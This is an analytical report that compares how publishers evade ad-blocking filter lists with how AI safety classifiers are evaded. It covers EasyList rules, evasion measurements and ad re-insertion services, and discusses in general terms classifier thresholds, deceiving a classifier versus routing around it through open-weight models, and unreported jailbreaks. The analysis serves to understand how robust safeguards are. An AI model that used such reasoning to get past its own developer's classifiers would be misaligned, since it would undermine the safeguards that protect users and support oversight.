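# What the ad-blocking arms race predicts about AI safety classifiers

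## How ad filters and AI safety classifiers decide what to block

An ad blocker is a program, usually a browser extension, that stops ads from loading or hides them once they have loaded. Most ad blockers use a filter list, a public text file of short patterns, written by volunteers, that identify ads by where they come from and how they are placed in the page. Publishers and advertising companies lose money when the patterns work, so they have spent about twenty years changing addresses and delivery methods to get past them. eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) puts the number of people who block ads above one billion, or 30% of everyone online, though eyeo makes Adblock Plus, one of the best-known blockers, and has an interest in a high figure.

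A safety classifier does a similar job for an AI system. It runs separately from the language model, automatically checks what users send or what the model writes back, and blocks what looks harmful, such as working malware. Safety classifiers also have opponents, who have been finding jailbreaks, or prompts that get past an AI system's safeguards, for as long as such safeguards have existed.

Researchers have measured ad blocking well over a long period, but the record for AI safety classifiers is short. The ad-blocking record may show whether a filter loses, holds or settles at a leakage rate its owner can accept when the people it faces adapt and have good reason to keep trying. Whether AI classifiers will fare the same way depends on whether the conditions that decided the outcome for ads also exist for AI. In the nearest published comparison, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in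 *Agentic AI*, compare ad blockers with recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters to ask whether AI agents will serve their users. They focus on who holds power over such tools and do not discuss the evasion of safety classifiers. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison, so the inferences from ads to AI are this report's own, and each source is evidence only about the field it studies.

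### The rules in EasyList

Rick Petnel started EasyList, now the most widely used filter list, in spring 2005 for a browser extension named Adblock. According to the project's own history, he wanted something "simple, effective, easy to understand [and] easy to edit". That simplicity became an advantage in April 2006, when a new version of the successor extension, Adblock Plus, began handling large lists of simple rules more efficiently than regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns such as "this word followed by any number". Four people, who go by Fanboy, MonztA, Khrin and Yuki2718, now maintain the EasyList family of lists with help from a forum.

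The list contains three kinds of rules. When a browser loads a page, it sends separate requests for the images, scripts and frames on it, and a network rule blocks requests whose addresses match the rule before they leave the browser. An element-hiding rule makes part of the page invisible, such as a box labeled "sponsorad" in the page's code. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) points out that browsers nearly always download the hidden material anyway. Hiding an ad therefore usually doesn't save data or prevent tracking. An exception rule switches off a network rule for specified addresses.

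In February 2019, Snyder and colleagues counted 71,217 ad-filter rules: 33,703 network rules (47.3%), 31,389 element-hiding rules (44.1%) and 6,125 exceptions (8.6%). The ratio of one exception to every five or six network rules gives a rough idea of how often rules block content their authors meant to allow.

*Understanding Regional Filter Lists* (Böttger, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports 74,564 rules in the EasyList version of 8 May 2024. Unless the earlier count used a different method, EasyList appears to have gained only about 3,300 rules in those five years, after gaining some 72,000 in the previous nine. Users' ad blockers apply more rules than that because they combine lists. The Brave browser's built-in blocker ships with roughly 100,000 filters, according to *Brave overhauls adblock engine, cutting its memory consumption by 75%* (Sahib).

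When a page makes a request, the ad blocker intercepts it and compares its address with the network rules. Adblock Plus' manual, *How to write filters*, lists options that limit a rule to scripts, to particular sites, or to requests that go to a domain other than the page's own. If no rule matches, the request goes out. If one does, the blocker looks for an exception, and a single matching exception overrides all matching blocks. If there is no exception, the blocker cancels the request or, where that would break the page, answers it with a blank file of the right type. Element-hiding rules apply last, to the content that has loaded. Adblock Plus also has "snippets", small scripts that run inside the page to deal with ads the other rules cannot block or hide.

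The default, then, is to allow. An address that nobody has described gets through.

### Three rules and a changed address

Take an invented news site, `news.example`, which gets its banners from an invented ad company at `adserver.example`. A list maintainer who wants to stop the banner has at least three ways to do it in Adblock Plus syntax:

- `||adserver.example^` is a domain rule. It blocks everything from that company's domain and its subdomains.
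- `/banners/*` is a keyword rule. It blocks any address, on any site, with a folder of that name in it.
- `/banner\d+/` is a regular expression. It blocks any address that contains "banner" followed directly by a digit. (The slashes at both ends mark it as a regular expression, which is why the keyword rule needs its asterisk.)

Now the address starts to change.

| Address | Domain rule | Keyword rule | Regular expression |
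|---|---|---|---|
| `adserver.example/banners/banner123.gif` | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| `adserver.example/banners/banner456.gif` | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| `cdn7.example/banners/banner456.gif` | misses | blocks | blocks |
| `cdn7.example/media/banner456.gif` | misses | misses | blocks |
| `news.example/media/k3f9.gif` | misses | misses | misses |
| `news.example/photos/banner2026.jpg` | misses | misses | blocks |

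Changing the file name would get an ad past a rule that listed its full address, but not past these three rules. A new domain gets it past the domain rule, and a new folder gets it past the keyword rule. In the fifth row, the ad comes from the publisher's own domain under a meaningless name, and none of the three rules blocks it. The maintainer can add a rule for that exact file, which works until the file is renamed, or block the whole `/media/` folder, which would also block the articles' pictures.

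The last row shows a different kind of error, in which the regular expression blocks a news photograph of a protest banner. Blocking something legitimate is a false positive, while letting an ad through is a false negative. The maintainer could allow the photograph with the exception `@@||news.example/photos/`, but anything else the site put in that folder, including ads, would also get through.

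*SST-Guard* (2026) examined sites that run Google Analytics, Google's service for measuring website visits, through their own servers. EasyPrivacy, a companion to EasyList that targets tracking, blocked 93.50% of the requests, but this result depended on a few rules written for Google's default path and unmodified parameters. About 72% of the domains had kept the default path. EasyPrivacy blocked nothing on 166 domains. The researchers reported the gaps, and EasyPrivacy's maintainers added rules.

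A wider survey found a much lower figure. In *From Third-Party to First-Party*, Böttger, Khouja and colleagues (2026) collected the addresses of scripts, from any supplier, that set or read tracking cookies belonging to the visited site itself. The May 2025 versions of EasyList and EasyPrivacy would have blocked 27.5% of those addresses. The two results are compatible because the first counts requests from a single product with a standard address, while the second counts script addresses across many suppliers, where the domain can differ on every site and so cannot go on a fixed list. Any success rate quoted for a filter should therefore come with a description of what was counted.

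### Classifiers, refusal training and the threshold

Ad filters use rules that match addresses and page code. A safety classifier works on text and is usually a trained model, with no list of patterns that a person could read.

When someone sends a prompt to a hosted model (one that runs on its developer's servers), an input classifier examines the prompt and an output classifier examines the answer, either complete or piece by piece as the model produces it. The input classifier can stop an exchange before the model writes anything, but a prompt may reveal little about the user's intent. The output classifier has better evidence because it sees the answer itself, but by then the model has done the computation and some of the text may already be on the user's screen.

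In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself, rather than a separate classifier, to decline harmful requests. The same network that could write malware therefore also has to identify harmful requests. A prompt that gets past either the model's refusal training or the classifier may still be stopped by the other, so developers use both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its classifiers as one of several safeguards, along with safety training, controls on who gets access, and offline monitoring.

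An AI safety classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests about computer security, 100 are harmful. At a high threshold, the classifier blocks 80 of the harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it blocks 95 harmful requests and 3,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks 15 more harmful requests and 2,800 more harmless ones. Most of the blocked requests are harmless at either threshold because harmful requests are so rare, and this can happen even with a classifier that is very accurate by ordinary standards.

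For Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of where it wants the line. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware;
- high-risk "dual use" work, such as writing exploits, which both attackers and professional testers do;
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign work, such as debugging and installing patches.

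Anthropic aims to block the first two groups. It also deliberately blocks a large fraction of the third, along with some of the fourth. It calls this band the safety margin. These requests are probably harmless and Anthropic would prefer to allow them, but it blocks them so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It can widen or narrow the margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

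The second group shows a limit that changing the threshold can't remove, because a professional tester and a criminal may send the same words. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but the text of a request is poor evidence of either.

A filter list has no threshold, since an address either matches a rule or does not, but shortening a rule's pattern is like lowering a threshold because it catches both more ads and more legitimate pages. Adblock Plus gives the example of the rule `adv`, which catches advertising addresses but also a page named `advice.html`.

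When a classifier blocks a request, the simplest response is a refusal message. The system can also pass the request to a weaker model that can help with the ordinary version of the question but lacks the more dangerous skills. The blank stand-in file does roughly the same for a web page: the user loses something, but the page keeps working. A false positive does less harm when the request is rerouted, so a developer who reroutes can presumably set a wider safety margin than one who refuses outright.

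### Who filters and who evades

In ad blocking, the user installs and runs the filter, picks the filter lists and can switch them off. uBlock Origin, a free blocker, comes with several lists already selected and lets users unselect any of them if it blocks too much. The publisher, or the advertising company behind it, tries to evade the filter.

Hosted AI reverses the roles in ad blocking. The company runs the filter on its own machines, and the evader is the user or a developer who has built a product on the company's model. Nobody outside the company can turn off any part of the filter. When a filter blocks too much, an ad-block user can write an exception in a minute, while an AI user has to persuade the company to change it or use another service.

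It is unclear whether ad filters or AI classifiers are easier to evade. A publisher can download EasyList and privately test new addresses against it as many times as it likes, whereas someone attacking a hosted classifier learns only whether each attempt worked and leaves a record of those attempts on the company's servers. This favours the AI company, but successful evasions of ad filters are more likely to be reported. A publisher has to show its ad to many people, any of whom may complain, and EasyList's maintainers can then fix the list for every user. Someone with a jailbreak may need it to work only once and has no reason to report it. Anthropic has opened a programme through which security researchers can submit jailbreaks for Fable 5, which partly makes up for the lack of user complaints.

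Ad-blocking extensions can do only what the browser permits, and Google, which makes Chrome, sells advertising. Hosted AI has no close equivalent to the browser maker, because an AI company's classifier runs on a system the company designed.

### Deceiving a filter and routing around it

People say that a filter "failed" in two different situations. One is deceiving the filter, where it examines the content and lets it through, as with the renamed banner or a harmful request disguised as a harmless one. The other is routing around the filter, where the content takes a path on which the filter does not run.

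A publisher can avoid network rules by writing an ad directly into the page with the article. The blocker then has no separate request to block and can only hide the ad. The clearest parallel in AI is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training unless someone trains it away, but it doesn't include the developer's classifiers, which are separate from the model.

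Some tracking is only partly visible to an ad blocker. When a site tracks visitors through its own server, the browser sends data to the site, which forwards it to the tracking company. The ad blocker can still inspect the browser's request, so a site that renames the collection path is disguising that request to get it past the filter. No browser extension can inspect the forwarded data, because it travels between two servers.

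Deception and routing around a filter call for different remedies. A sharper pattern or a better-trained classifier helps against deception but does nothing about traffic that takes another path. To stop that traffic, someone has to filter the other path, and the defender may have no access to it. But routing around a filter has drawbacks for the evader too. A site that forwards its tracking data has to run and pay for the server that does it, and a person who switches from a hosted model to a downloadable one needs the hardware to run it and may have to settle for a less capable model.

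## The case that filters always lose: how publishers evade filter lists

A publisher can change an ad's address in minutes. To block the ad again, someone has to notice the change, write a rule that catches the ad without breaking anything else, and get that rule to millions of browsers. Pessimists argue that this difference in effort means filters always lose, and researchers who study web tracking often seem to agree. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes trackers as continually evading filter lists because the lists are static.

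*Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs EasyList's edit history from November 2009 to December 2018 and combines it with users' complaints and traffic records for ad servers. It identifies 15 methods of evasion, eight of which researchers had not studied before. For about half of the 15, the edits show how many sites or servers the editors caught using the method.

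| Method | Cases in EasyList's history |
|---|---|
| New domains for ad servers | 15,500 domains and IP addresses by January 2019 |
| New path in the ad's address | 644 websites |
| New attributes for the ad's element in the page | 311 websites |
| WebSockets (a lasting connection between page and server) | 291 websites, 137 ad servers |
| WebRTC (the browser's channel for video calls) | 220 websites, 139 ad-server domains |
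| Ad scripts written into the page itself | 142 websites |
| Ads shown as background images | 40 websites |
| Randomised page code | 15 websites |

These are evasions that somebody noticed, so the table may understate the methods that worked best.

The other seven methods vary a lot in importance. Many sites detect an ad blocker and hide their articles until the user switches it off. Some tie an ad to part of the article, so that blocking the ad also removes that part, and some abuse exception rules. EasyList still had no fix for a trick that users reported in May 2015, in which a click opens the article in a new tab and the old tab turns into an ad. Alrizah and colleagues found only one report of an internet provider inserting ads into pages on their way to the reader, and no reports of anyone cracking the cryptographic keys that mark a site's ads as acceptable.

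### New domains, paths and names

When a filter rule blocks an ad company's domain, the company can register another for a few dollars. EasyList contained 505 ad-server domains in 2009 and 15,500 in January 2019. Editors added 8,541 domains belonging to one network, PopAds, from September 2016 on, or about ten a day. (Alrizah and colleagues also say that PopAds and six other networks together owned about 20% of the listed domains, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.) The total overstates how many domains were active at any one time, because editors were slow to delete dead ones and had removed only 38 of PopAds' domains.

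Listing a domain does seem to reduce its traffic. Of 6,903 ad-server domains, 52% had lost their traffic three days after they were listed. Most of these were listed on the day they became active, because EasyList's volunteers and Adblock Plus' developers run programs that check for new domains. To measure the longer-term effect, Alrizah and colleagues compared 30 traffic records from before listing with 30 from after for each of 1,400 domains. The difference was statistically significant for only 61%.

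The other 39% is weak evidence for the pessimists' view that those domains survived the block. The traffic figures cover all visitors, and most people don't run an ad blocker, so even a perfect block might barely lower a domain's traffic. The 61% is no stronger evidence for the optimists, because traffic to a listed domain also falls when a network abandons it and opens a new one.

A publisher can change the path, or the attributes of the ad's element in the page, without getting a new domain. An ad network can make these changes for all its customers at once. Clients of one network, Yavli, made up 47.6% of the sites that changed paths and about 88% of those that changed attributes.

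*The Ad Wars* (Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian, 2017) recounts how Facebook altered the identifiers in its page code to get its ads past the filter lists. EasyList's maintainers responded to this kind of evasion with rules that hide a box based on its contents, such as a link containing the word "ad". Alrizah and colleagues found that 57% of the filters using the new syntax were for Facebook, which suggests how much work one determined site can create for maintainers.

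### Using the publisher's own domain

Serving an ad or tracking script from the publisher's own domain takes more effort, because the publisher has to host the file and keep the copy up to date. But the filter list's maintainer then can't block the whole domain without blocking the site.

A publisher can go further and write the script directly into the page, which leaves no separate request to block. In May 2018, EasyList began having the browser refuse these inline scripts on chosen sites, and the table lists the 142 websites it added in the first six months. Publishers can also bundle an unwanted script into one file with code that the page needs, so that a blocker has to let the script through or break the page.

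In 2021, Chen, Snyder and colleagues measured how often known scripts evade filter lists in these ways (*Detecting Filter List Evasion With Event-Loop-Turn Granularity JavaScript Signatures*). They reasoned that a script's URL is easier to change than its behaviour, so they tried to recognise scripts by their behaviour.

The researchers modified the Chromium browser to record each script's actions on a page, such as reading a cookie, creating an image or sending a request. A browser runs scripts one at a time, in turns, and they reduced each turn to a signature of its actions in order. They kept only turns in which the script used stored data or the network, and dropped signatures with fewer than 13 actions because an expert checking by hand had found that short ones matched unrelated scripts. Then they searched the scripts that got through for the signatures of scripts that EasyList or EasyPrivacy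 blocked.

In October 2019 they ran this on 87,941 of the 100,000 most popular websites. They found 3,589 distinct scripts that shared a signature with a blocked script and still got through, and 12.48% of the sites had at least one. Counting every appearance of these scripts on a site:

- 65.79% were the same code at a different address;
- 29.10% were different programs that contained the same library or piece of code;
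- 4.13% were inline copies;
- 0.97% were bundled with other code.

Messari.io served a slightly outdated copy of Google Analytics under the name `wutangtrack.js`. Dynatrace, which sells a script for monitoring websites, pasted all of the script's 203,000 lines into its own home page.

The 12.48% is weaker evidence of deliberate evasion than it looks. In the researchers' breakdown by host, 6,412 of the 11,546 appearances of unblocked external scripts came from google-analytics.com itself, at only four addresses. A maintainer could probably have blocked these with a handful of rules, but copies spread over thousands of publishers' domains would need far more. Chen and colleagues also stress that their categories don't establish motive, since developers bundle and move scripts for speed or security too. And the cases they describe are trackers, which work unseen, whereas an ad has to appear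 on the page, where an element-hiding rule may still hide it.

### Channels the blocker cannot see

A bug in Chrome prevented extensions from intercepting WebSocket connections, so ads sent over them bypassed the filter. Adblock Plus (2014) opened a ticket on the problem more than two years before Chrome fixed it in April 2017. In the meantime, uBlock Origin and AdGuard, another blocker, worked around the bug by inserting code into each page. The code sent a dummy web request before each WebSocket message and blocked the message if that request matched a rule.

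Some sites had a clear interest in keeping the gap open. In August 2016 an employee of MindGeek, which owned Pornhub, argued against letting Chrome extensions block WebSockets. *Pornhub Bypasses Ad Blockers With WebSockets* (2016) reports that a tester then visited some of MindGeek's sites with Adblock Plus on and still saw ads. Bashir, Arshad and colleagues crawled popular sites before and after the fix and found a "small but persistent group" of advertising and analytics companies using WebSockets (*How Tracking Companies Circumvented Ad Blockers Using WebSockets*, 2018).

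Some sites began sending ads over WebRTC to evade filter lists. Raymond Hill, who wrote uBlock Origin, told The Register (2017) that this was becoming more common. In May 2018, EasyList and Adblock Plus began blocking ads sent this way.

This kind of evasion works only until somebody fixes the bug, as Le, Markopoulou and Shafiq argued in *CV-INSPECTOR* (2021), but new gaps keep turning up. *Measuring Abuse in Web Push Advertising* (2020) looked at ads that arrive as browser notifications, delivered by scripts that run in the background. Two popular blockers failed to stop those scripts from installing themselves, and EasyList's rules matched fewer than 2% of the requests the scripts then made.

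More recently, *Local Frames* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) found a gap in how some blockers handle a very common web feature. A web page can create an empty frame inside itself and fill it with a script. The frame has no web address of its own, so blockers should treat it as part of the page that created it. Some attributed it to the wrong site or to none, and so applied the wrong rules or no rules. Of 21,965 sites, 14.3% made requests from inside such frames that the filter lists would normally block. By comparison, WebSocket connections to advertising and analytics companies had appeared on just over 1% of sites.

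Ukani and colleagues found 19 flaws in six tools, and most of the makers have since patched theirs. The 14.3% is the share of sites where a user with a vulnerable tool was exposed, and users of other blockers may have noticed nothing. The researchers could not tell whether any site meant to evade blockers. Advertisers have used these frames for more than 15 years, for ads that expand or move around the page. An innocent explanation would hardly reassure a pessimist, because it would mean that filters can fail without anyone trying to beat them.

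### Disguised names

Publishers can also disguise a tracker's name in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to find the server behind a web address. A CNAME record in this directory makes one name an alias for another. *A machine learning approach for detecting CNAME cloaking-based tracking on the Web* (2020) gives an example similar to the following. The site `news.example` creates the subdomain `stats.news.example` and makes it an alias for `metric.adserver.example`. When a reader's browser requests the subdomain, DNS directs it to the ad company's server. A blocker that checks only the subdomain's name treats the request as one to the news site itself.

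To use the disguise, a publisher has to change its DNS settings and trust the tracking company with part of its domain. In *The CNAME of the Game*, Dimova, Acar and colleagues (2021) call online tracking "a whack-a-mole game". They found the disguise on 9.98% of the 10,000 most popular sites, and its use grew by 21% over 22 months. uBlock Origin had begun looking up the real name behind an alias in 2019, but only in Firefox.

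A newer measurement suggests that aliases are becoming less important. *SST-Guard* found Google Analytics running through publishers' own addresses on 6,314 of the 150,000 most popular sites. Most of those sites used a subdomain, but only 26.5% of the subdomains relied on an alias. The others pointed straight at a server, which defeats the lookup because there is no second name to find. Publishers may not have chosen this setup to defeat blockers, since most of these servers were on Google's cloud, the default option.

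When the data went directly to Google, one rule could protect readers on every site that used Google Analytics. In the worst case, maintainers now need a separate rule for each site. The few rules written for Google's default settings still catch most of the requests, but 223 of the sites encoded their requests so that those rules didn't match, and Stape, a company that hosts such servers, offers a template for this. Pessimists can fairly say that the high block rate depends on publishers not bothering to encode their requests, and that it will fall if more of them do.

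### Paying a service to put the ads back

The most expensive method is to hire a company that re-inserts ads after a blocker has removed them. Publishers had tried asking readers to switch their blockers off, but about three-quarters of users in one survey said they would leave the site instead. Peter Blum of Instart Logic, which sold re-insertion, told The Register that ad blocking would put publishers out of business and reporters out of work if it kept growing.

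Le and colleagues describe how such a service works:

1. A script on the page checks whether an ad is missing.
2. If so, it sends a disguised request to the service's server.
3. The server decodes the request and gets a new ad from an ad server.
4. The server disguises the ad and sends it to the browser.
5. The script rebuilds the ad.
6. The script inserts it into the page.

A site can do the check in step 1 with bait, a file that an ad blocker is likely to block. Business Insider's pages requested a file called `advertising.js` and stored a cookie recording whether it loaded. A publisher could skip the check and send every reader's ads through the service, but that would cost more.

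Step 2 is hard to block with an ordinary filter list because the request can go to a random subdomain and a random path, sometimes thousands of characters long. So in 2018 Adblock Plus started a separate anti-circumvention list. Adblock Plus staff control this list, so they can change it without the EasyList community's agreement and send out updates every hour.

The new list also allows stronger rules. At first it mostly hid re-inserted ads after they had loaded, but in November 2018 it gained a type of rule that stops scripts. If the circumvention code depends on an object named `EX`, for example, the rule makes any script that tries to read `EX` fail, so the ad isn't re-inserted. To write the rule, somebody has to reverse-engineer the site's code to find that name, and the site can then change it.

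Much of the work on the list is keeping up with such changes. The maintainers updated it every 2.3 hours on average, about 8.7 times as often as EasyList. The list stayed at 400 to 500 rules through 2019, so they were mostly rewriting existing rules. Reuters' website alone caused 671 changes in 17 months, more than one a day.

Le and colleagues built CV-INSPECTOR to find evading sites automatically. It loads a page four times with an ad blocker and four times without, and compares the requests and the changes to the page. The strongest sign of evasion was randomness in the addresses of the site's own scripts. The researchers trained the program on 2,321 pages they had labelled by hand. It classified 93% of pages correctly but missed 16% of those that evaded the blocker.

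The program did less well on the open web, where evasion is rarer. It flagged 91 of some 29,300 pages from popular sites, loaded with EasyList alone, and 79 of those flags were correct. The researchers also checked a random sample of 380 pages that it had passed, and 35 of them showed ads despite the blocker. If that sample was typical, the program missed roughly 2,700 pages. Le and colleagues do not make this estimate, and some of those pages may have shown ads that EasyList had never covered. But it suggests that nobody knows how much evasion succeeds, even on popular sites.

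The CV-INSPECTOR paper also tested the anti-circumvention list on about 700 pages that had got past EasyList. With the list on, the tool still flagged more than a third of them as evading the ad blocker. But on 360 sites that Adblock Plus' staff were watching closely, it flagged only five. The stronger rules seem to work where somebody keeps them up to date, but there are too few people to do it.

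Companies still sell ad re-insertion. Ad-Shield (2023) says it recovers 90% of blocked page views and has overcome more than 4,000 filter updates aimed at it, and Ad-Shield (2026) says its product works on readers who use Adblock Plus. These are advertising claims, and independent measurements might differ a lot. Even so, the 4,000 updates show that filter-list maintainers haven't given up.

### Why the rules are easy to evade

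Le and colleagues trace successful evasion to weaknesses that any filter list would share. A rule has to be precise to avoid blocking legitimate content, so it depends on details that the publisher mostly controls. If the maintainer broadens the rule to allow for changes in those details, the publisher can make its ads look more like its articles, until any rule broad enough to catch the ads also damages the page.

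The rules are also public, and maintainers can't keep them secret because every user's blocker needs a copy. Circumvention companies can follow each edit to the anti-circumvention list, so they can find out which of their tricks has stopped working about as soon as users' browsers get the update.

Finally, rules take time to reach people. For years, users' copies of EasyList updated only every four days, although Adblock Plus later cut this to one. A publisher earns money when somebody sees an ad, and a rule that arrives the next day can't take that money back. This delay is probably the pessimists' best argument, because a service that changes its addresses faster than the lists update can profit even if every address it has used ends up on a list.

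The argument depends on evasion costing less than it earns. Le and colleagues found that the anti-circumvention list names only about 927 of the million most popular sites, and suggest that the price of circumvention services may explain why there are so few. The list surely misses some, given the results of their spot check. But even Ad-Shield, which has every reason to tell publishers that blockers can be beaten, describes traditional circumvention in *Adblock Recovery Strategies* as difficult to set up and effective only "in the first few weeks", after which new filters make it less effective.

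## The case that filters hold: why most blocking rules keep working

Snyder and colleagues found that EasyList's old rules matched far more often than its new ones. If publishers could defeat any rule by changing an address, the oldest rules should have stopped matching anything years ago. Optimists take the old rules' survival as a sign that most publishers never try to evade the filters, because evasion costs money and the gains rarely last. Some researchers go further and argue that the blocker should win even against publishers who do try, because it has more control over the browser than the page has.

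### Ten thousand sites for 74 days

Between 24 July and 5 October 2018, Snyder and colleagues sent an automated browser to 10,000 websites every day. These were the 5,000 most popular sites in a ranking by the analytics company Alexa and 5,000 chosen at random from the rest of the top million. The browser opened each home page and up to three pages linked from it, roughly 30,000 pages a day. It logged the pages' requests without blocking any, and the researchers compared the log with an up-to-date copy of EasyList to see which rules would have matched.

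Over the 74 days, 90.16% of the network and exception rules never matched a request. Only 4,038 rules matched any, and about 5% matched on an average day.

The 90% figure is a poor measure of how many rules publishers had evaded. A rule written for one small site can match only if the crawler visits that site, and most of the web was outside the sample. The crawler also came from an American data centre, which some sites block. Pessimists can still use the figure, which *SoK* cites as evidence that filter lists fill up with stale entries. Some of the unused rules surely were stale, since half of the rules that editors did remove had been on the list for more than 3.8 years.

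The rules that did match are better evidence that filters keep working. Editors added 2,202 rules during the study, and about the same share of new and old rules matched at least once (9.45% and 9.84%). But each old rule that matched did so an average of 6.14 times a day, compared with 0.65 for each new one. One rule from September 2010 blocks images, embedded objects and frames with `.com/ads/` in their address. It matched 748,330 requests, or about 10,000 a day. The rule had been public for almost eight years, and any publisher could have escaped it by renaming a folder.

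By a rough calculation from the published figures, that single rule accounted for about two-fifths of all matches by old rules. Without it, old rules would average about 3.5 matches a day, still five times the average for new ones. New rules also had less time to match anything, which may explain part of the gap.

The averages also have a survivorship problem because they leave out rules that never matched, so an old rule that every publisher had evaded would not lower the figure for old rules. The comparison does show that a small group of broad rules, aimed at words such as "ads" or at big advertising domains such as doubleclick.net, kept blocking a lot of traffic for years, but it can't show that a typical rule lasts.

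A small group of rules does most of the blocking. Snyder and colleagues built a version of Adblock Plus that checked 3,259 frequently used rules before each request and the other 36,000 or so in the background. When a background rule matched, the blocker added it to the rules checked first. On 10,000 sites, this version blocked more than 31,000 requests and let through only 138 that the full list would have stopped. The researchers had chosen the 3,259 rules because they matched on these sites, so the blocker would probably do worse on others.

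### How advertisers reacted to new rules

If a publisher evades a new rule, the blocked file should reappear at another address, and the rate of blocking should rise when the rule arrives and then fall back. To look for this pattern, the researchers tracked the files blocked by rules that had stayed on the list for at least 14 days. They identified each file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents, so they could recognise it under a new name.

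| Change to the address | Times seen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New domain | 1,612 | `cs03.etcodes.com` became `cs03.et-cod.com` |
| Banner dimensions removed | 176 | an ad's address lost `160x600` |
| Moved to the site's own domain | 84 | CNN moved a file from `ssl.cdn.turner.com` to `cdn.cnn.com` |
| Advertising keyword removed | 73 | Etherscan changed `/images/ad/` to `/images/gen/` |

Two pairs of domains account for 684 of the 1,612 domain changes. In 499 of those, a file moved from one of Google's advertising domains to google.com. Google may have had reasons other than avoiding ad blockers, but the move put the files on a domain that no filter-list maintainer could block outright.

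Snyder and colleagues found no statistically significant reaction across all the files that new rules blocked. Blocking rates did not generally return to their pre-rule levels. Some companies did evade the rules, but most seem to have left their files where they were, at least for the weeks the study could observe.

However, the crawl was poorly suited to detecting the most determined evaders. The browser blocked nothing, so sites that disguise their ads only after detecting a blocker would not have done so. Circumvention services usually work that way, according to Le and colleagues. The researchers also left out element-hiding rules, so they did not count evasion through changes to a page's code. Changing one character in a file gives it a different hash, so matching by hash would miss the altered copy. The test for reactions ignored files under 50 kilobytes to avoid confusion from common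 logos and tracking pixels, which must have excluded plenty of small ads too. The counts in the table are therefore a minimum.

A gradual move to first-party or server-side tracking would also barely show up in 74 days of data from one summer. Böttger and colleagues found signs of such tracking on over 54% of the sites they analysed in 2025. Many of these sites may not be evading anything, though, because ordinary third-party scripts can also set the cookies they looked for.

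Matching scripts by their behaviour gives a more favourable picture of filters than pessimists' use of the method suggests. *Improving Web Content Blocking With Event-Loop-Turn Granularity JavaScript Signatures* (Chen, Snyder and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of their study of script behaviour, reports 68,278 appearances of scripts that the lists blocked and 12,044 appearances of matching scripts that got through. By that count, the lists stopped about 85% of the appearances. Evasion was about as common on obscure sites as on popular ones. The researchers also wrote 586 new rules for copies that had only moved to a new address, the most common kind of evasion they found, and maintainers had already accepted many of these rules when the paper came out.

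The 85% covers only code that some rule already blocks somewhere, so it excludes trackers that nobody has ever listed. *SST-Guard* cites an estimate that filter lists miss over a quarter of trackers, which would still mean they catch most of them.

### What evasion costs the evader

Snyder and colleagues think evasion is "unlikely to be effective in the common case", and give three reasons.

An ad company typically gives its customers a line of code containing its script's address, and each customer pastes the line into its own pages. If the company moves the script, those pages stop showing ads until somebody edits them. The company can avoid this by keeping the old address working, but then the existing blocking rule keeps working too. Networks that rotate their domains, as PopAds did at about ten a day, must have found a way to update their customers' pages automatically. Once a company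 has done that, it can keep changing addresses with little further work.

Caching is harder to get around. A browser reuses its copy of a downloaded file when a page requests the same address. If the address keeps changing, the browser has to download the file each time, which slows the page and raises the company's bill for serving it. Writing the script into the page has the same drawback, as Chen and colleagues point out, because browsers generally don't cache inline code separately. It can also make the page appear later.

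Filters also keep working because companies expect maintainers to block them again if they get around a rule. Generating new domains or disguising code takes investment, and the user's software still controls what it downloads and displays. EasyList's notice to advertising companies, in the copy kept by uBlock Origin, says those with revolving domains will be "blocked without warning" and adds, "If the domain changes we will update the filters."

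Nobody measured these costs, and researchers disagree about them. Chen, Snyder and colleagues write that a site can move a script again "at little to no cost" each time a list catches up. Both views can be right, because a publisher that copies a script to its own server has one reference to edit, whereas an advertising company may have thousands of customers whose references need editing.

The crawler may also have found little evasion in 2018 because many publishers weren't losing enough money to bother. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that 11% of people worldwide blocked ads in 2016. The estimate came from PageFair, which sold publishers a way to show ads despite blockers. eyeo's figure for 2026 is 30%. The two companies may count differently, but if blocking has grown anything like that much, publishers now have a stronger reason to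 pay for evasion than they did in 2018.

### Blocking every outside script

Filter-list maintainers can also make evasion more expensive. *No Winners In Battle Between Ad Blockers and Those Trying To Circumvent*, by Martin Delaney, describes how they raised costs for publishers that kept switching advertising domains. Delaney co-founded Yavli, the network whose clients account for many of the changed paths and attributes in EasyList's history.

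By this account, maintainers spent many months adding each new domain to the list, and the advertising companies kept moving to another. Then the maintainers blocked all third-party scripts on the sites involved, which are scripts from any domain other than the site's own. Moving to a new domain no longer helped the companies, because the rule didn't depend on the domain's name. This reversed the blocker's usual default, so on these sites it stopped any outside script that nobody had approved.

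To keep such a site working, a maintainer has to find every useful script it loads from elsewhere, write exceptions for them and keep the exceptions up to date. Delaney calls this a heavily manual process, and it would be hopeless across the whole web, but it seems to have worked as a punishment for a limited number of sites. The maintainers refused to write exceptions for audience-measurement services such as Google Analytics. A publisher that had switched domains to recover some advertising revenue could therefore no longer count its visitors who blocked ads, and it needed that data to sell advertising.

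Delaney says this ended the domain switching, but advertising companies then began combining ads with articles on the publisher's server or sending them through channels that blockers could not easily control. Maintainers responded by writing rules for individual sites, which usually worked only briefly.

Ads that get past a blocker are also worth less. Well-known brands hesitate to force ads on people who have chosen not to see them, and advertisers have trouble verifying that such ads ran properly, so the remaining buyers pay less. Delaney says circumvention's greatest weakness is volatility, because a company can't build a lasting business on code that ad blockers keep breaking. The article gives no figures, but Delaney sold circumvention and had every reason to play these problems down, which makes the admission more believable than the success rates such companies advertise.

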